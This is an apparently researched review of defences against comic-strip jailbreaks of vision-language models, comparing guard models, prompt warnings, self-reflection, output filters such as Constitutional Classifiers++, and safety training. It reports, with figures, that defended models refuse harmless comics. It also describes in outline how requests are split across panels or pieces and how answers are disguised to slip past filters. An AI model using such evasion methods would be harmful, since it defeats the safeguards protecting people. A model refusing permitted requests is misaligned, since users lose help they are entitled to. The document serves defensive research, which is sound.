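Zhang and colleagues tested two guard models, Llama Guard and LLaVA Guard, with GPT-4o and comics that spread the request over several panels. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

| Type of request | No guard | Llama Guard | LLaVA Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 85.4 | 84.2 | 48.8 |
| Violence | 82.0 | 80.0 | 56.7 |
| Self-harm | 88.7 | 77.3 | 68.0 |
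| Fraud | 79.9 | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Sexual content | 81.7 | 74.3 | 76.2 |
| Average of all eleven categories | 81.3 | 78.4 | 67.0 |

Llama Guard stopped fewer than 4% of the attacks that had worked without it, and LLaVA Guard stopped about 18%. LLaVA Guard helped most with hate speech and violence, where a single picture can look harmful on its own, and much less with fraud. Checking each panel separately would produce this pattern. The hate speech result also suggests that some panels were less harmless than Zhang and colleagues describe.

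Zhang and colleagues don't state which versions of the guards they used or how they supplied the panels, so it is unclear how much of each comic the guards received. They describe Llama Guard both as a moderator of text and images and as an example of text-based filtering. A version that processed only the typed prompt would have missed the story, and Llama Guard 3 Vision could have taken only one image. LLaVA Guard's training data consists of single images, so it either processed the panels separately or received them joined together, a format it was not built for. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a check of the whole sequence could do.

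The guards may also have failed for reasons unrelated to stories, since some guard models do poorly even on single images. *SingGuard* (2026) measured this using F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.0025 at detecting weapons and 0.19 at detecting violence. Llama Guard 4 scored well below 0.7 on most of the image sets.

Zhang and colleagues didn't run any harmless comics through the guards, so the cost of LLaVA Guard's 14-point improvement is unknown.

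### Warnings in the prompt and changes to the image

Tan and colleagues used their matched harmful and harmless comics to measure how defences affect harmless requests. A defence that works by recognising harm should stop a comic that asks for a scam email, for example, but not one that asks for advice on spotting scams.

One of the defences tested, AdaShield, adds a fixed written instruction to the prompt for the model to examine the image and text step by step and refuse if it finds harmful intent. Another, Attack-as-Defense, combines a written safety instruction with small changes to the image's pixels meant to trigger the model's safety behaviour. Altered-pixel attacks use the same method to bypass that behaviour.

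Both defences lowered the ensemble success rate on most models. On the two large Qwen3-VL models, the rate fell by more than 80% in relative terms, with the instruct version dropping from 86% to below about 17%. The Gemini models remained substantially vulnerable under both defences, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most vulnerable of all. Attack-as-Defense often lowered success slightly more than AdaShield did and generally caused fewer refusals.

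Tan and colleagues report that, with defences in place, the ensemble refusal rate for harmless goals rose by more than 80% on five models: Qwen3-VL Instruct 8B and 235B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and Gemma 3 12B.

These figures must be percentage points, because two of the five models refused no harmless goals before the defence. Each model therefore refused at least one version of more than 80 of the 100 harmless goals. In one example, several smaller models answered "I am sorry" to a comic about how to introduce yourself.

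The ensemble measure overstates how often a person sending one harmless comic would be refused. With four versions per goal and independent refusals, a model that refused 35% of harmless comics would have an ensemble refusal rate of 82% (1 − 0.65⁴). The ensemble rule also makes models look more vulnerable to harmful comics, so a defended model could be better at distinguishing harmful comics from harmless ones than its ensemble rates suggest. An assistant that refuses a third of harmless comics would still be very frustrating to use.

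Refusals also depended on the kind of writing. Under the defences, the models refused harmless comics most often for social media posts, less often for instructional guides, and comparatively rarely for articles. But articles were also the format in which harmful goals succeeded most often, both before and after the defences. The models seem to have reacted to the format as well as the harm.

A written warning gives only limited protection against comics. This is unsurprising, because *Safe in Its Own Words* found that such guidance works less well when the harmful instruction is inside an image.

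### Asking the model to check its answer

In self-reflection, the third defence that Tan and colleagues tested, the model answers first. A second prompt instructs it to judge whether the answer was harmful, and a third instructs it to rewrite the answer safely. The researchers separated judging from rewriting because, in early tests with a single follow-up prompt, smaller models often correctly labelled their answer as harmful but still repeated it.

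They conclude that self-reflection lowered attack success only modestly but had minimal impact on harmless requests. Their detailed results for three smaller models are more mixed. These are ensemble rates, in per cent:

| Model | Follow-up prompts | Harmful goals that succeeded | Harmless goals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 89 | 0 |
| | One | 47.5 | 41 |
| | Two | 13.5 | 54 |
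| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | None | 86 | 13 |
| | One | 47 | 73 |
| | Two | 54 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | None | 90 | 6 |
| | One | 84.5 | 7 |
| | Two | 68 | 6 |

On Gemma, self-reflection worked very well against harmful comics but also made the model refuse more than half of the harmless goals. On Qwen, it stopped 44 of the 200 harmful goals with no measured downside for harmless requests, but 68% of the harmful goals still succeeded. The two-step version can be preferable to the single prompt. On Llama, it stopped slightly fewer harmful goals but interfered with far fewer harmless requests.

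The keyword-based refusal detector may have counted some useful answers as refusals. A model that has just reviewed its own answer may say "sorry" for the first version before giving a useful second one. Tan and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Self-reflection also takes time and computing power, because the model has to produce a verdict and usually a second answer. The operator must withhold the first answer until the check is complete, or the user will already have read it.

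### Screening the answer

A separate filter can check the answer instead. Harmful answers that an attacker can use are normally in plain text, so the filter doesn't have to follow the story or undo any other disguise. It can also catch these answers whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and answered anyway.

Azulay and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a text classifier with only 0.6 billion parameters, on answers to their picture cipher, in which drawn symbols stand for the words of a request. The classifier flagged most of the harmful answers and few of the refusals, without having to decode the symbols. Answers to comics should be just as readable, but the test didn't include any.

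The test is also weak evidence about false alarms, because refusals are easy to recognise as harmless and Azulay and colleagues left out ordinary help on sensitive subjects. The judges in Tan and colleagues' audit were much worse at classifying that kind of help. A company that used similar classifiers as live filters could block a lot of legitimate advice about fraud, sex or drugs.

#### Constitutional Classifiers

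Anthropic has published much more detailed tests of its own filters, Constitutional Classifiers. They are named after a written set of rules about what is allowed, which a language model uses to generate training examples for the filters. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

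The first version checked the prompt and the answer separately, and testers found two ways around it. They could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces within a longer text and have the model put them together, much as a comic spreads a request over panels. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by giving dangerous chemicals harmless names, so that only someone who knew the code would recognise the answer as harmful.

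*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement, called an exchange classifier, that reads the answer together with the prompt. It checks the answer in batches as the model writes, so it can stop a response partway through. Requests scattered in pieces often become detectable at this stage, because the model reassembles the pieces when it answers.

Reading everything with a capable classifier increased the cost of the filters by 50%, so the researchers added a cheap first check. This check, called a linear probe, uses the internal values h that the protected model has already computed while processing each token:

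p(harmful) = σ(W·h + b).

Training sets the weights W and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a probability. The probe averages over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

In a one-month trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system recorded its decisions without enforcing them. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the false-alarm rate could be lower than 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computing cost.

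The new design doesn't account for all of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues reran the older system, which checks prompts and answers separately, it flagged only 0.073% of traffic. The exchange classifier alone flagged 0.038%, slightly less than the final system. The final system's clearest advantage is that it needs little computation.

The evidence on resistance to attack comes from paid testers who tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on at least six questions and each answer scored at least half as well as one from an unprotected model.

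| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer checks | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 |

Testers found one vulnerability in the final system. They would have found about four at the older system's rate, so the difference could be partly luck. They found eight across the three newer systems together, where the older rate would have produced about 19, and this is better evidence that reading both sides of a conversation helps. Nobody found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions. Expert testers outside the paid programme found such attacks on the two-stage system without the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

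These filters cover only weapons of mass destruction, which most conversations have nothing to do with, and this helps keep false alarms rare. A filter for harassment, fraud or disinformation would have to judge far more ordinary writing, including fiction and news. The main experiments also don't test comics, so the results support output screening in general but don't measure how often comic jailbreaks succeed.

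An answer may also be harmless by itself but harmful when read with the comic. In the surprise-party example, the reply "Keep Friday evening free" reveals the party only if the comic has shown Maya wondering why her friends bought candles. The filter would need the pictures as well as the typed prompt to catch this. Forcing an attacker to disguise the answer still has some value. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly in plain language, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the output.

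### Guard models that see every image

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of a whole-sequence check. It studies sets of pictures that are harmless separately but unsafe together, such as scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. The researchers collected 1,434 unsafe sets and the same number of safe ones. For most of the unsafe sets, language models wrote a scenario and divided its clues among several pictures, which image generators then drew. Three commercial models and then human annotators checked the results.

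The researchers used four-fifths of the sets to train MiShield, a guard based on Qwen3-VL-8B. It identifies the important things in the pictures, explains how they are connected, and then gives a verdict. These are the results on the remaining 574 sets, in per cent:

| Model | Unsafe sets caught | Safe sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6 | 99.3 |
| OpenAI moderation, pictures joined | 16.4 | 96.5 |
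| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 45.0 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.4, pictures joined | 58.5 | 89.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1 | 67.3 |
| MiShield | 92.0 | 90.2 |

Llama Guard 4 can take several images, but it caught almost none of the unsafe sets, so being able to receive a whole sequence does not ensure that a model understands it. GPT-5.4 caught far fewer unsafe sets when the researchers joined the pictures into one image. Claude Opus 4.6 caught slightly more unsafe sets than MiShield, but it wrongly flagged about a third of the safe ones.

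MiShield wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe sets, which would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If 100 of every 10,000 picture sets were harmful, then at the rates in the table MiShield would catch 92 of them and wrongly flag about 966 of the safe ones. Passing flagged sets to a slower, more accurate check would make more sense than blocking them automatically. MiShield's errors included linking innocent objects into a story about illicit trade and, conversely, mistaking pills and a digital scale for the packaging of sweets.

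Writing an explanation before the verdict may help, but the evidence is confusing. Lv and colleagues removed one part of the explanation at a time and report that accuracy fell from 91.1% to between 88.0% and 90.8%. They say they used their four-billion-parameter model, but 91.1% is the score of the eight-billion-parameter version. The smaller model scored 87.6% with the full explanation, lower than every shortened version. They also don't report results for a version that gives a verdict without an explanation.

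Most of the unsafe test sets came from the same process as the training sets, so MiShield might do worse on new material. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) found this problem in detectors for pictures and captions that are harmless alone but harmful together. Training on labels greatly improved detection on similar examples but transferred poorly to other kinds of harm. MiShield did better when Lv and colleagues left some risk categories out of its training. It had the highest accuracy of the models they tested, but the test used their own dataset. None of the sets included a typed prompt or a jailbreak attempt, so nobody knows how well MiShield would detect a comic attack.

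### Safety training with several images

A model does not need a guard if it recognises what the pictures mean together and responds safely. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, used pairs of images to train models to do this. In one example, a picture of a camera and a picture of a bedroom can imply illegal surveillance when the question links them.

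The defence trains models on about 4,000 examples. For each one, a larger model wrote an answer that describes the pictures, works out the possible harm, and responds safely. The training data also includes 500 additional ordinary questions to keep the models useful. On the hardest test, where neither the pictures nor the typed question are openly harmful, training reduced the attack success rate on InternVL2.5-8B from 84.5% to 0.2%. Three other open models also ended below 2%.

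These results look almost perfect, but the test contains only harmful requests, so a model that warned about every pair of pictures would do just as well. Ding and colleagues provide a better check with MSSBench, an existing test that uses the same harmless question with two different pictures. One picture makes the situation safe and the other makes it risky. The table gives the share of each that InternVL2.5-8B handled correctly, in per cent:

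| Safety training | Safe situations | Risky situations |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 99.7 | 3.0 |
| Text only | 99.3 | 1.0 |
| Single images, mostly plain refusals | 63.3 | 60.3 |
| Single images, reasoned answers | 88.3 | 35.4 |
| Image pairs, reasoned answers | 87.7 | 40.0 |

Training on single images with plain refusals made the model more likely to refuse a request that came with an image, even a harmless one. It refused 49% of the safe instructions when they came with a blank white image and 38% when they came without an image. The gap was larger for Qwen2-VL-7B after the same training, at 42% and 18%.

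Reasoned answers led to fewer unnecessary refusals but also caught fewer risky situations. Using image pairs instead of single images raised the score on risky situations by less than five points, which suggests that much of the benefit on this test came from how the researchers wrote the answers. Image pairs helped a little more on SIUO, the test of safe pictures with safe words, where the share of safe answers was 71%, compared with 64% for single images.

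Ding and colleagues' training method reduced the share of safe situations that the model handled correctly by 12 percentage points, although they write that it has no trade-offs. Their claim does hold for general ability, since average accuracy on five ordinary benchmarks rose from 60.5% to 61.3%. The trained model still handled most of the risky situations badly.

The method worked on kinds of harm that the researchers left out of the training data, which is encouraging. But two pictures linked by a typed question are simpler than a comic, where the order of the panels can matter and the typed prompt may ask only for the rest of the story. The models are also several generations old.

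### Proposals without a trial on comics

A simple defence would be to turn the comic into text before checking it, though none of the comic studies has tested this. One model would receive all the panels in order, along with the typed prompt, and briefly summarise the story and what the user wants. A text filter would then check the summary, and the main model would answer only if the summary passed. For the party comic, the summary might read, "Friends are planning a surprise party for Friday, and the user wants to know what will happen." A filter with a rule about surprise parties could easily catch that, even though no single panel reveals the plan.

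Filtering a written summary of each comic would let operators use text filters, which are better developed than image filters, and give them a readable record of why the system blocked a comic. But the filter's accuracy would depend on the summary. The model that writes it might overlook a small detail, soften the harmful part, or follow an instruction written inside the comic. It could also invent a sinister story from innocent pictures, as MiShield sometimes does. Every comic would need an extra pass through a model that reads images, though operators could skip this step for prompts without pictures.

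Zhang and colleagues call for filters that analyse coherence across panels, but they don't describe how one would work. Azulay and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's internal activity and raising an alarm when its early and late layers represent an image very differently. This could help detect their disguised objects, where the harmless word is strong in the early layers and the dangerous one in the later layers. Its usefulness for comics is less clear, because a comic's meaning may develop gradually even when the story is innocent.

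Azulay and colleagues also propose adding visual jailbreaks to safety training data. If these include comics, the data should also include harmless comics in the same style, or the model could learn to refuse the format, as happened with plain refusals and single images. Tan and colleagues' templates already provide both harmful and harmless comics. A developer that trained on them would need different comics for testing, because a model could learn to recognise the five layouts without getting better at understanding stories.
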